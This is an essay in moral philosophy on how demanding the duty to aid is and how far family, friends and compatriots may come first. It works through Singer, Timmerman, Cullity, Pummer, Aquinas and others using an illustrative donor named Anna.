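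Sobel is right that the size of Joe's loss can't settle whether he may refuse, since Sally's is bigger. But his argument shows only that we need some other reason to think Joe may refuse, not that Joe must donate. A plausible reason is that the kidney is his. Sobel's point is most serious for Anna when her own loss is small. If she says that giving up the clothes and the phone is too much to ask, she has to explain why half a child's life isn't too much to ask of somebody else.

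### Accepting the demands

Some philosophers accept that morality may be this demanding. Koltonski thinks Singer may be right that the duty to aid leaves well-off people almost no room for their own lives, but he also thinks people have a moral right to that room. Both can be true because the state of the world is to blame for the conflict. Political and economic institutions wrong Anna as well as the poor insofar as they keep so many people in desperate need. She has a legitimate complaint against them, but it doesn't reduce what she must give, and it doesn't cover need that no institution caused, such as the damage from an unforeseeable earthquake.

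Others soften the demands by separating wrongness from blame, even when the person knows the facts. Suppose Anna gives a tenth of her income because she knows she would abandon a stricter rule. Some consequentialists would say that she acts wrongly when she keeps money that could do more good, but isn't to blame, since she is following the best rule she will keep. Defenders of the permission would still object, because they think she does nothing wrong.

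Wrongness and blame may also be hard to separate. *Obligations of Feeling* quotes John Stuart Mill's view that to call an act wrong implies that the person deserves some punishment, if only from their own conscience. If Mill is right, an act that deserves no reproach isn't wrong. *Morality Is Still Demanding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this idea to reconcile the two sides. It argues that when Sidgwick and Singer call an act obligatory, they mean only that it is what you have most reason to do. Most people mean something closer to Mill's view, and falling short of perfection doesn't automatically deserve blame.

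This removes some of the disagreement. Everyone here can accept that preventing a death would be better than adding to Anna's pension, and many would agree that she deserves no blame for keeping the money. But a consequentialist who thinks she has done wrong should expect her to feel at least some guilt. On Mill's view, she has done nothing wrong if she has nothing to feel guilty about.

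## Adding up demands that never stop

Suppose Anna decides that the clothes, the meals and the phone aren't worth half a child's life, and spends the $5,500 on nets. A week later other children are still at risk, and another $5,500 would do about as much good as the first. Next year she will have another $24,000. Someone who has pulled a child out of a pond can go home, but Anna never reaches a point where the next gift matters noticeably less than the last.

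People who meet Singer's argument often object more to its endless demands than to the size of any one gift. In the comments on JonahS's *Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader finds it easier to live with never giving than with saving ten lives and refusing to save an eleventh. That is a poor reason to save nobody, but it describes how an endless duty feels. Another reader imagines finding a child in the same pond day after day, and says he would soon ask where the parents were and why nobody had put up a fence. A third answers that a fence may be the best solution at a pond, but telling people about malaria won't make them deal with it.

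### Unlucky Lisa

Travis Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, argues that Singer's case leaves out an important detail, which is how often you meet drowning children. Readers therefore assume that it has hardly ever happened before and won't happen again. Readers can be certain that you must ruin $200 worth of clothes once to save a child without believing that you must do it every day of your life.

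Timmerman offers a more detailed case of his own. Lisa's bank tells her that hackers are taking $200 from her account every five minutes and will continue until she comes in person to put a hold on it. Because of a legal loophole, the bank won't refund her, and if the account runs dry it will seize her possessions to cover the debt. The bank is across the street from her work, but on the way she finds hundreds of newly formed shallow ponds with a small child drowning in each. Pulling a child out takes about five minutes, so each rescue costs her $200. Nobody else is there to help, and any child still in the water when she enters the bank will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

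The case is aimed at the version of the strong principle that requires you to prevent something bad unless you would sacrifice something nearly as important. Lisa has no family or dependants, so the principle would require her to keep rescuing children until she had little left beyond a studio apartment and a healthy diet. She would lose her house, her car, her books and her art. People might accept that if it happened once, but Lisa could never rebuild her life, because she would face the same choice each day about whatever she had earned.

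Timmerman thinks that on at least one day in the next eighty years, it is permissible for Lisa to stop the hackers early enough to afford a trip to the theatre. One such day is enough for his argument, because the principle allows no exceptions. He doesn't say how many children she must save, though he is inclined to think it is a great many.

He considers two objections. The first is that Lisa must keep going. Impartial consequentialists will say so, and he doesn't expect to convert them. But Singer wanted to show that people who aren't consequentialists are already committed to the strong principle, and anyone who thinks Lisa may go to the theatre isn't committed to it.

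The other objection is that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable, as Singer himself has argued. Timmerman replies that this would count against our intuition about the drowning child as much as our intuition about Lisa. If both intuitions are reliable, the principle is false, and if neither is, the drowning child case gives us no reason to believe it. Singer can still say that the principle seems true in the abstract, but that defense would not rely on the drowning child.

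This reply is a little too simple, because readers may well disagree about the theatre, while nearly everyone agrees about the pond. A passer-by who knew only that Lisa had let a child drown so that she could see a play would think her as bad as someone who leaves a child in a pond to save a pair of shoes. If she is excused, it is because of the children she has saved on other days. So anyone who sides with Timmerman has to explain how those rescues can affect what she owes to the child in front of her.

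Timmerman concludes that we must give as much as we would have to sacrifice in Lisa's position. But with Anna's $24,000, Lisa could save 120 children over ten hours, while Anna could avert only about two deaths at $11,000 each. Each dollar Lisa gives therefore saves far more lives than each dollar Anna gives, so if Lisa may ever stop, Anna may presumably stop sooner.

### Why a fixed multiplier can't stop the series

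Scheffler's multiplier was meant to leave people room for their own lives, but it works badly when the demand repeats. Suppose each gift costs Anna one unit of good and gives others ten, and M is 5. She must make the first gift, since 10 is more than 5 × 1. After a hundred gifts she has lost 100 units and others have gained 1,000, which is still ten times as much. The hundred gifts taken together pass the same test as each of them did alone. In general, if B is greater than M × C for every gift, then

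B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + … > M × (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + …)

however many gifts there are. Adding up her losses doesn't help Anna, because the gains to others add up just as fast.

She could choose a higher M, but that would also let her refuse many small favours. Noggle credits the political theorist James Fishkin with showing that any principle strong enough to require you to save one life at little sacrifice becomes overwhelming when there are millions of such lives, while a weaker one would hardly ever require you to help. Noggle's example is a man who has always dreamed of learning the guitar, which matters to him a quarter as much as his eyesight. The lessons cost $5,000, and he assumes that the money could instead save 2,500 people from going blind with trachoma, an eye infection, at $2 each. He needs a multiplier of 10,000 to justify the lessons. With that multiplier, he could also refuse to spend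 a dollar on a bottle of water to put out a fire about to destroy a stranger's $10,000 car.

Noggle's price for preventing blindness is very low, and Anna would need a multiplier of only about 85 to keep her pension. But even with that multiplier, she could let a neighbour's $80 bicycle burn to save herself a dollar.

The series eventually ends, because each gift hurts more as Anna gets poorer. If, as assumed earlier, equal percentage cuts in spending hurt equally and averting a death costs $11,000, a multiplier of 100 would let her stop when she was living on about $13,700 a year. With a multiplier of 10, she would have to continue until she was living on about $1,400. She now spends $36,000 on necessities and commitments, so even the higher figure would require her to give up more than half of that spending.

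### A limit on the total

The simplest solution is to limit how much anyone must sacrifice over a lifetime. Suppose Anna's limit is $200,000, and she reaches it at sixty-five after giving $5,000 a year for forty years. On her way home, she then finds a man who has collapsed on the pavement, and calling an ambulance would cost her $1. Under this rule, she may walk past him because she has already reached her limit.

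Noggle thinks every view with such a limit has this result, and that it is especially embarrassing because people defend these views by appealing to intuition. He includes Liam Murphy's view that nobody has to do more than their fair share, and Brad Hooker's rule that people must help others until the personal cost adds up to something significant. Hooker admits that it can sound mean to say you have done your part, but he can't see how else to keep morality from becoming outrageously demanding.

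Making an exception to the limit for trivial costs wouldn't work, because Anna can always give another dollar to buy nets. If she must always accept a loss of one dollar, the limit never takes effect.

Noggle's own solution, which needs no line, is that we must make other people's welfare one of the central projects of our lives, alongside our families and whatever else we care about most. Someone with such a project needn't pursue it at every opportunity, but some omissions would show that they had given it up. Noggle imagines Edmund, who wants to climb six mountains and has climbed three. A billionaire's lost necklace is lying in a shallow pond, and the reward would more than pay for Edmund's next expedition. If he refused to wade in, we would doubt that he still cared about the mountains. Similarly, someone who left a child drowning in the pond could hardly claim to be committed to helping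 people, even after years of generosity.

This explains why Anna may skip a gift but not a rescue, but it is less useful for deciding how many gifts she may skip. Noggle defends the vagueness, saying that we can usually tell whether a student is serious about philosophy without counting the books they have read. But a student who reads too little harms mainly themselves, whereas strangers go without help if Anna is too easily satisfied that she is serious.

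### Judging each gift or the total

*The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), by the philosopher Garrett Cullity, centres on whether to judge gifts separately or together. On what he calls the iterative approach, Anna treats each person she could help as if they were the first, and asks only whether the next gift would cost her too much. On the aggregative approach, she also counts what she has already given.

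Cullity takes the iterative approach seriously. A kind person's reason to help someone is that the person needs help. In a passage Koltonski quotes, Cullity asks how your past help to others could be relevant to whether you care enough about this person. The "thousand-and-first person" needs help as much as the first did. This reasoning leads to what Cullity calls the Extreme Demand, that Anna must keep giving until nobody is left to save or until the next contribution alone would be too great a sacrifice. Since no single film or dinner is worth a life, she would have to give up nearly all of them.

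Cullity nevertheless rejects the Extreme Demand. In his book he imagines that wherever he goes he meets people whose lives he could save with a small sacrifice, and that their number is practically unlimited. He finds it more plausible that he may save lives in the mornings and have the afternoons to himself. His argument for this, which he restates in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2009), starts from much smaller duties. If you could reunite someone with a dear friend just by passing on some information, it could be wrong not to do it. Koltonski's example is paying a musician's subway fare to an audition.

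Cullity then argues that if it is wrong for someone to have a thing, her wanting it can't oblige anyone to help her get it. A gangster's wish to fire his jammed gun, for example, is no reason to help him repair it. So if the musician's ambition obliges you to pay her fare, it can't be wrong for her to pursue a career in music. But the Extreme Demand implies that it is wrong, since she could be using her time and money to save lives. People who accept the Extreme Demand would therefore have to deny that you have a duty to pay the fare.

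He thinks the same applies to saving lives. Living is good for people largely because of friendships, achievements and projects, so these are part of the reason to pull someone out of a pond. We can't then start from the duty to save a life and conclude that it is wrong to pursue the things that make the life worth saving.

The philosopher Richard Arneson replies that this confuses what is right with what is good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his point, a pleasure is still good for the person who has it, even if they ought to have spent the money on somebody else. If Anna gives $1,000 to poorer people who spend it on enjoying themselves, they gain more from it than she would have. She therefore does more good by giving it away, whether or not they were right to spend it that way.

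In a review of *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Brand-Ballard doubts that Cullity can generalise from the gangster. The gangster's aim is wrong in itself, but the musician's would be wrong only because she could do something better. Her interest in music is still a reason to save her from drowning, and nothing outweighs it, because leaving her to drown for not being altruistic enough would help nobody else. Brand-Ballard concedes only that, if you could save just one of two people, the Extreme Demand would favour the more altruistic one.

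These replies seem right. They also apply to most of the people Anna could help, who have no spare money and so wouldn't be breaking the Extreme Demand by having friends or playing music. Cullity's argument is stronger against Singer's claim that he is only drawing out what people already believe. Most people believe the musician does nothing wrong by going to the audition, and Singer has to ask them to give up that belief, though Cullity doesn't claim to have shown that it is true.

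Cullity's test applies to Anna's total sacrifice. She may refuse to do more when that total would be substantial enough that other people could be required to help her avoid it. This protects her friendships, and probably her pension. According to the summary of *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of his book, his view is "not puritanical, but is still demanding", because some kinds of personal spending remain indefensible.

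Cullity's test has trouble with a person who has already reached the limit of what it requires and then comes across a child drowning in a pond. He answers that she can save the child and subtract the price of her ruined trousers from next month's donation. Noggle points out that this doesn't help someone with no donations left to make, such as a doctor who has spent twenty years with Médecins Sans Frontières.

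### Letting past sacrifices count

Spending $1 to call an ambulance may save the man on the pavement, while $1 spent on nets prevents about one five-thousandth of a death at best. So a limit could depend on what Anna's next dollar buys as well as how much she has given. Theron Pummer takes this approach in *The Rules of Rescue*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that the more you have sacrificed for others over your life, or will sacrifice, the more the benefit of helping again must exceed what it would take from you before you have to help. The multiplier M therefore rises with your lifetime total.

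Pummer gives no schedule for Anna, so this one is invented for illustration. Suppose M starts at 100 and doubles each time her total sacrifice grows by one unit. A unit is about what she would lose by living on half her usual spending for a year. Each year she can give up $5,500 worth of clothes, meals and gadgets. She then loses 0.2 units and others gain 58, about 280 times as much. The illustration leaves out any cuts to the $36,000.

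| Gifts already made | Total sacrifice | M | Must she make the next gift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 174 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.4 | 264 | Yes |
| 8 | 1.6 | 303 | No |

After eight years Anna has given $44,000 and averted about four deaths, and she may stop giving. She was never required to give up her pension, because the good that would do is only 85 times her own loss. But she must still pull a child out of a pond, even if it ruins $100 worth of clothes, because her loss would be so small that the benefit would be about 33,000 times as great.

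Pummer also counts future sacrifices, which gives Anna some freedom over timing. If she will in fact make eight gifts later, she needn't make one this year. But if she puts them off every year and never makes them, she was wrong to keep the money.

The schedule helps Lisa only if it gets steeper as the total rises. An evening at the theatre costs her $200, and the same money could save a child, which would do about 14,000 times as much good. If M rose by a steady 100 for each unit, she would have to live on half her usual spending for more than 140 years before she could go. If M doubled with each unit instead, she could go after about seven years.

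A schedule that lets Lisa see a play will also let other people leave children in ponds. After a sacrifice of a little over eight units, M would pass 33,000 and Anna could refuse to get her clothes dirty to save a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that no past sacrifice should ever release you from saving a life when the sacrifice required is so small, but also that you needn't go on saving children through hundreds of ponds. These two claims are hard to combine, because each pond in the series may only dirty your clothes.

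One way to combine them is to ask how much a person would have to give up to meet every demand of that kind. A retired donor who comes across a drowning child could save every drowning child she is ever likely to meet and give up very little, but Lisa would have to give up everything. This is close to Cullity's idea that we should judge a person's whole policy. But the answer depends on how we sort demands into kinds, and Anna could always call this year's malaria a different kind of demand from last year's.

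### Whether past neglect raises the debt

If having given in the past can release Anna from giving now, having kept everything might require her to give more now. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person normally has to help only when others would gain at least ten times what she loses. If she has wrongly ignored many such chances, she might now have to help when they would gain only nine times as much. The encyclopedia suggests that people who take up charity work when they retire, to "give back", may be responding to this.

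Suppose Anna has a colleague, Ben, who earns the same and has never given anything. By sixty, Anna has made her eight gifts. On the invented schedule, her multiplier is now 303 and Ben's is still 100, so he must give in some cases where she may refuse. Anna has also given away $44,000 while Ben has kept his money, so the same gift would hurt him less. He therefore owes more than she does, even without a penalty for never having given.

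It is harder to say whether his multiplier should also drop below 100. The children he could have helped at thirty gain nothing if he makes up for it now, and ignoring them doesn't give a child who needs a net this year a stronger claim on him. But Ben has had thirty years of comforts he wasn't entitled to. The permission exists to leave people room for a life of their own, and he has already taken more than it allowed. This seems a good reason to lower his multiplier somewhat, but he would still have a claim to his own life and wouldn't have to die to save two strangers.

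Neglect also requires that Ben had chances to give and passed them up. Someone who was too poor to give until she was fifty has sacrificed as little for strangers as he has, but she should start with the full 100.

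## Deciding how far family, friends and community may come first

The earlier calculations set aside the $6,000 for Anna's brother on the assumption that she may count his loss as if it were her own. If she may not, his need counts no more than a stranger's, and spending the money on nets would do about twice as much good.

### Godwin's fire and the thought too many

William Godwin argued that if you could save only one person from a burning building, you should save Archbishop Fénelon rather than his chambermaid, even if she were your mother. His argument combines the claim that some lives are worth more than others because of what they contribute, which few people now accept, with the claim that a person's relationship to you has no bearing on what you should do for them. Even if all lives are worth the same, the second claim implies that you should save two strangers in one room rather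 than your mother in another if you can reach only one room.

The Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *William Godwin* reprints a later version of the argument, in which a valet replaces the chambermaid and may be your father or brother. Godwin considers the objection that you owe your father gratitude for raising you. He replies that a person's benevolence deserves esteem, and your father's would be just as admirable if he had shown it to somebody else's child. He adds that you and I can't both be right to prefer our own benefactors, because mine can't be both better and worse than yours.

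Gratitude is a response to what someone has done for us, not an estimate of their merit. If Anna's brother once paid her rent for a year, she owes him something even if she knows kinder men. In the same way, if she had borrowed $500 from him, she couldn't settle the debt by paying someone more virtuous.

Godwin conceded that in ordinary cases people might provide for their own relations first, because society had no better way of deciding who should look after whom, and families at least gave each person somebody to turn to. But he insisted that more urgent needs would constantly override this. Thomas reports in *William Godwin* that Godwin later came to count his own book's condemnation of the private affections among its errors.

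Singer ran into the same difficulty in his own life. In 1999 Michael Specter reported in the New Yorker that Singer and his sister were spending tens of thousands of dollars a year on carers for their mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. Singer admitted that this was probably not the best use of his money, and said that such decisions were harder than he had thought. Critics called him a hypocrite. That doesn't count against his argument, since he has never claimed to live up to it. But if he had sent the money to a famine charity and left his mother without care, most people would have thought he was neglecting a duty. This is a problem for his theory, which implies that he was giving in to a weakness by paying for her care.

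Bernard Williams's best-known remark on this subject concerns a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks that she is his wife and that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough to make him save her.

The remark counts against Godwin and many of his opponents. The man in the example reaches the right answer, but Williams still objects because the man stopped to check whether a principle allowed him to favour his wife. The same objection seems to apply to anyone who tells Anna to work out whether her brother's loss passes a multiplier.

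The usual answer is that a principle can justify an act even if the person acting never thinks about the principle. The man should simply save his wife, and philosophers can explain afterwards why he was right. The complaint also has less force when there is no emergency. Anna has weeks to decide about the $6,000, and her brother would hardly feel betrayed to learn that she had first checked her bank balance and other commitments, though he might if she showed him a comparison between helping him and donating mosquito nets.

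### A permission or a duty

Saying that Anna may put her brother first is different from saying that she must. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, sorts positions by whether they accept the permission, the duty, both or neither. Most people accept both, while Kagan accepts neither. Scheffler, in his early work, accepts only the permission. W. D. Ross accepted duties to particular people but no permissions, so on his view Anna is never free to choose.

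Whether Anna has a duty to favour her brother or only permission to do so matters if she sends the $6,000 to the malaria charity and tells him she can't help. If she only had permission, she has done nothing wrong and may even have acted admirably. If she had a duty to him, she has wronged him, and he has a complaint against her that he doesn't have against the thousands of other people who could also have paid.

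Either way, only Anna may give her brother priority. If she sat on the board of a fund that pays for rehabilitation, she couldn't move him ahead of needier applicants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you may likewise save your child instead of two strangers, but another rescuer with the same choice must save the two strangers.

Psychologists have found that most people's judgments fit a duty to put family first better than a mere permission to do so. In *What We Owe to Family* (2020), Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young asked participants to judge characters who helped a relative or a stranger. When there was only one person to help, participants thought better of characters who helped a stranger than of those who helped a relative. When characters had to choose between the two, participants judged those who helped the stranger to be less good and less trustworthy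 than those who helped the relative. Participants also judged people more harshly for neglecting a relative than for neglecting a stranger.

This is what we should expect if people think that helping family is owed and helping strangers is generous. But the researchers also found that when a character's role called for impartiality, participants preferred the one who helped the stranger. In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), Jim Everett and colleagues similarly found that participants preferred a friend or spouse who favoured people close to them over one who treated everyone's welfare alike, but didn't have this preference for a political leader. The results could partly reflect self-interest, since anyone would like a friend who puts friends first. They don't show that the duty is real, but they do show that Singer is asking people to change their thinking more than he would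 be if everyone saw helping family as an optional indulgence.

Lange, drawing on Scheffler, describes three ways in which a duty to someone close is stronger than a duty to a stranger:

- Cost. You may have to risk your life to save your own child from a river when you could refuse the same risk for a stranger's child.
- Precedence. If your sister and a stranger both need help and you can help only one, you may have to help your sister, even if the stranger's need is somewhat more urgent.
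- Conflict with other duties. Anna could break her promise to cover Friday's shift because her brother needs driving to hospital, when a stranger might need a graver emergency to justify it.

Some philosophers find it strange that Anna has a special duty to her brother, because she never agreed to be anyone's sister. Lange calls this the voluntarist objection. One reply is that a long relationship involves something like consent, since Anna has accepted her brother's help and encouraged him to rely on hers. This doesn't cover a sibling she has never met, but it isn't obvious that she owes such a sibling much. The other reply is that some duties don't require consent. Neither Singer nor his opponents can easily object to this, because nobody consents to the duty to save a drowning child.

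### Why closeness might matter

Some philosophers explain these duties by general ones that could hold between any two people. Anna might owe her brother money because she promised it, because he once supported her, or because he has come to depend on her. On this account, the family tie does not itself create a duty. Anna would owe a stranger who had paid her rent for a year just as much as a brother who had done so, and she might owe her brother no more than anyone else if he had never done anything for her.

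Scheffler and the philosopher Niko Kolodny think the relationship itself matters. Part of valuing a friendship is seeing your friend's needs as giving you reasons that other people's needs don't. Someone who claimed to value a friend but felt no more reason to visit them in hospital than to visit the patient in the next bed would have misunderstood what friendship is. On this view, Anna's relationship with her brother gives her further reasons to help him without weakening her reasons to help strangers. The view also explains why some ties count for little. If her brother had bullied and robbed her, their relationship wouldn't have much value to protect.

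The philosopher Simon Keller objects that people don't usually think about the relationship. When Anna pictures her brother unable to work, she worries about him, not about their relationship. Kolodny can answer that valuing a relationship means caring about the person in it. In *Partiality* (2013), Keller instead argues that special treatment responds to the value of the individual. Anna's brother matters in his own right, and their relationship is the background condition that lets his value give her special reasons.

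Keller's account describes the experience of caring for someone very well, but it handles strangers awkwardly. The child who needs a net is just as valuable as Anna's brother, so the relationship, not his value, must explain why he comes first. If the relationship makes his value a reason for Anna to act, while the child's value gives her no reason, she has no conflict to resolve, which is surely wrong. Keller could say that everyone's value gives her ordinary reasons, and that a relationship lets a person's value give her stronger ones. In practice this is close to what Scheffler and Kolodny believe.

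Williams grounded partiality in a person's central projects, the ones that give them reason to go on living. Sarah Stroud, in *Permissible Partiality*, takes a similar approach to the lopsided attention people give to a friend in crisis. This approach is good at explaining why partiality is permitted but poor at explaining why it is a duty. Anna could give up the cello without wronging anyone, but she would wrong her brother if she dropped him as a project. Defenders of the approach reply that a relationship is a joint project, which one partner can't simply drop. Of the three accounts, this one protects strangers least, because it would justify favoring almost anything Anna had built her life around, including the shelter.

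Consequentialists can defend partiality indirectly, by arguing that the world goes better if people mostly look after those they know. Sidgwick argued that we know far more about what will help our families than about what will help people far away. Frank Jackson put the argument in terms of probability in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). We can better predict the effects of our acts on a small group of familiar people, so looking after that group is often the best bet. He compares this to policing a football crowd. Officers who each watch one section do better than officers who roam the stadium looking for trouble, even though no section matters more than another.

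Knowing people well justifies much of the priority we give them in ordinary life. Anna, for example, knows which clinic her brother would attend and whether he would keep going. But a police officer watching a quiet section of a crowd should leave it if a fight breaks out in a section nobody is watching. A poor district with a lot of malaria is rather like the unwatched section, and researchers have already done most of the predicting about what would help there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a well-off person can't really doubt that $1,000 will do more for people facing starvation than for his own family.

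The philosopher Michael Smith tests the indirect defence more directly in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009). Bloggs can give $100 to his child or to a stranger, and he knows that the stranger would benefit slightly more and that nothing else differs. Most people think he may give it to his child, but the argument from better information cannot justify that choice. If they are right, partiality needs a basis besides good results.

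Anna's reason to put her brother first probably comes from their relationship, with the indirect argument as useful support. None of the accounts makes strangers matter less, which is important for deciding how far that priority goes.

### The advantage of having a well-off sister

If special duties direct money towards people with prosperous relatives, they make an unfair distribution worse. Anna's brother is lucky to have a sister with $24,000 to spare. A man at the shelter with no family has nobody who owes him $6,000, and a mother in northern Nigeria may have a dozen devoted relatives who are all as poor as she is.

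Scheffler set out this objection in *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994). Lange explains it with three people, A, B and C, who begin with the same duties to one another. A and B then become close. They already benefit from the friendship itself, and now each also has first claim on the other's help. C loses in three ways. A and B will show each other the generosity they might have shown C. If A can help either B or C but not both, C will lose out. And A's duty to B will sometimes override a duty to C.

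The standard reply is that friendship adds duties to the friend without reducing what we owe anyone else. This is a good reply if we can afford to meet both sets of duties. Suppose Anna owes $5,500 to strangers and may keep the rest. If she pays for her brother's rehabilitation out of her pension savings, strangers still get all they were owed, and the only loss is to her retirement savings. If she takes the money from the $5,500, strangers get less than she owes them.

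This reply is weaker when A can't afford to help both, because a duty to C that always gives way to the duty to B does little for C. It also doesn't address the complaint that C has lost the generosity A might have shown. But abolishing special duties wouldn't necessarily help C. If Anna stopped feeling that she owed her brother anything, he would lose $6,000, and she might spend the money on a holiday.

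The objection therefore limits what Anna can justify doing for her brother, but it doesn't prove that she owes him nothing. It is strongest when people use family duty to pass on large advantages, such as a house for each child, while others lack medicine. Rehabilitation that would let a man work again is much easier to justify, though his need would be a poor reason to give him more than the rehabilitation costs.

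### Neighbours, compatriots and the order of love

People often describe family as the innermost of several circles, with neighbours, fellow citizens and the rest of the world further out. In January 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, a Catholic, used this idea to defend the Trump administration's immigration policy. According to Religion News Service's *Pope Francis takes aim at Vance's definition of 'ordo amoris'* (2025), he told Fox News that you love your family, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and "after that, you can focus and prioritize the rest of the world". When critics objected, he told them to look up *ordo amoris*, the order of love, an idea that goes back to Augustine and that Thomas Aquinas developed in the thirteenth century.

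Vance asked whether anyone really thinks his duties to his own children are the same as his duties to a stranger thousands of miles away. First Things' *JD Vance States the Obvious About Ordo Amoris* takes his side, and most people agree with him on that question. Aquinas would agree too, since he argues in *Question 31. Beneficence* (translated on New Advent) that we ought to do most good to those most closely connected with us, as a fire gives most heat to what is nearest.

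But Aquinas says that we should sometimes help a stranger in extreme necessity before our own father, if our father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another is in greater need, he writes, "it is not possible to decide, by any general rule" whom to help, so the decision takes a prudent person's judgment. Different ties also call for different kinds of help. We owe relatives help in family matters and fellow citizens help in civic ones, so being Anna's compatriot doesn't entitle someone to rank second for every kind of help.

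It matters whether closeness adds weight to a person's claim or puts them ahead in a queue. If it adds weight, a stranger with a great need can still come before a neighbour with a small one. In a queue, the rest of the world gets help only after everyone nearer has had enough, which will never happen, because every country always has unmet needs. Vance's "after that" sounds like a queue, which Aquinas doesn't support and Augustine supports even less. Augustine observed that we can't help everyone, so we should attend to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closer, and he compared this to drawing lots between people with equal claims.

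Pope Francis replied in February 2025 with his *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops*, in which he told the bishops of the United States that Christian love "is not a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people. He wrote that the true order of love is found in the parable of the Good Samaritan and in a fraternity open to everyone.

The parable is good evidence against favouring compatriots, because the Samaritan helps a man from a hostile people while the victim's own priest walks past. It is less clear about distance, since the injured man was lying on the Samaritan's road, and it doesn't show that a parent owes no more to her own child than to a stranger. *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, by the theologian Stephen Pope (2026), combines the two ideas better. It argues that Christians should order their loves according to their own lives and abilities, but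 must give high priority to the very poor, both at home and abroad. Contending Modernities, a University of Notre Dame site, quotes an exchange in which Pope agrees with the First Things editor R. R. Reno that we can't love every neighbour in the same way, but denies that this allows us to ignore the rest of humanity.

Much of the quarrel was about mass deportation rather than help. Francis objected to it, though he accepted that a nation may protect itself from violent criminals and regulate migration. A government that deports people acts against them, whereas Anna merely fails to give a stranger money. Even if she should put her brother first when she gives, she may not rob somebody to pay for his treatment. In the same way, a duty to favour fellow citizens would not by itself justify harming foreigners.

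Whether people have a duty to favour their fellow citizens depends on what those citizens share. In *The Justification of National Partiality*, Thomas Hurka asks whether favouring your nation is more like favouring your family, which most people approve of, or favouring your race, which they condemn. He thinks the answer depends on whether the people involved have a history of doing good or suffering together. Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, lists things that can bind a nation, including territory, ethnic origin, language, religion and political institutions. Favouring people because of their ethnic origin looks uncomfortably like favouring them because of their race. Shared institutions are a better basis, because citizens pay for one another's schools and hospitals and have to obey the same laws.

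That gives Anna some reason to support her compatriots through taxes and voting, which fits Aquinas's idea of civic help for civic ties. It gives her much less reason to prefer them in her private giving, because she has never met most of them and they depend on her no more than the families in Nigeria do. But she knows some of the shelter's regular guests, and what she owes them is more like what she owes a friend.

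Singer's critics have long complained that he ignores such ties. In *Outsiders* (2004), he quotes Raymond Gastil's objection to "the flatness of his map of obligation". Giving more weight to people close to us would change less than Gastil might hope. Earlier figures suggest that money spent on nets buys about 150 times as much healthy life as money spent through a rich country's health service, or 75 times if we halve the estimate for nets. Even on the lower figure, Anna would have to give her fellow citizens 75 times the weight of foreigners to prefer health spending at home on these grounds, which is more than almost anyone gives even their own children.

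### Weighing her brother against a stranger's life

Hurka and Esther Shubert have proposed a way to measure these priorities. On their view, you have a duty to promote everyone's good, which is stronger for people close to you, and a permission, with its own weight, to favour yourself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration, your duty to promote your child's good is five times as strong as your duty to promote a stranger's, and the permission lets you count your own good up to ten times as heavily as a stranger's. Since ten divided by five is two, your own good may count at most twice as heavily as your child's.

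The weights also permit larger sacrifices for people close to you than for strangers. If you may give up two units of your own good to provide a stranger with one, you may perhaps give up three or four to provide your child with one.

The illustration has no figure for a brother, so suppose first that he gets the same weight as a child, which is five. If we assume, optimistically, that rehabilitation doubles his consumption for thirty years, he gains 30 units on GiveWell's scale, or 150 after weighting. The $6,000 would produce about 63 units if spent on nets, after halving for the doubts about aid. Anna therefore has a duty to pay for her brother's rehabilitation, and sending the money to the charity would wrong him.

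The answer changes if rehabilitation does less for him or if he counts for less:

| Years of doubled consumption | Brother's gain with a weight of 2 | With a weight of 3 | With a weight of 5 | Gain from nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 63 |
| 15 | 30 | 45 | 75 | 63 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 63 |

If the benefit lasts only ten years, even a weight of five doesn't give Anna a duty to put her brother first, but she might still be permitted to. Suppose she may favour him as strongly as she may favour herself, by ten to one. His 10 units then count for 100 in deciding whether she may help him, which is more than 63. So she must pay for him if the benefit lasts for more than about thirteen years, may do either if it lasts for between about six and thirteen, and must give to strangers if it lasts for less than about six. Separating the duty from the permission gives her a range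 of cases in which she is free to choose, which seems more realistic than a single cutoff.

A harder test is a case where the same $6,000 would certainly save a life. Suppose that on the way to the clinic Anna passes Theron Pummer's pond, where saving a child costs $6,000, and her only money is the $6,000 for her brother. The child's life counts for 116 units. With a weight of five, her brother's 150 units are still more, which implies that she should walk on to the clinic. That conclusion is very hard to believe, and Aquinas's remark about a stranger in extreme necessity seems much closer to the truth.

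A weight of about three avoids this. Her brother's 30 units become 90, which is less than the 116 at the pond but more than the 63 from nets. Anna must then save the child in front of her, but otherwise puts her brother's rehabilitation ahead of the malaria charity. Any weight between roughly 2.1 and 3.9 gives the same result, but this depends on the halved estimate for nets. On GiveWell's own figure, $6,000 would produce 127 units, so with a weight of three the strangers would come first. Somebody who trusts GiveWell completely can defend paying for the brother as a duty only by giving him a weight above four. They would then have to let the child in the pond drown, unless the duty to rescue someone in front of you counts separately from this calculation.

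People who dislike this arithmetic may prefer Aquinas's view that there is no general rule. The numbers are too precise, and because GiveWell's unit measures consumption, it misses much of what Anna's brother would gain from work, such as company and self-respect. But people who judge without numbers still have to decide about the pond and the nets, and numbers make it easier to see when two answers are inconsistent.

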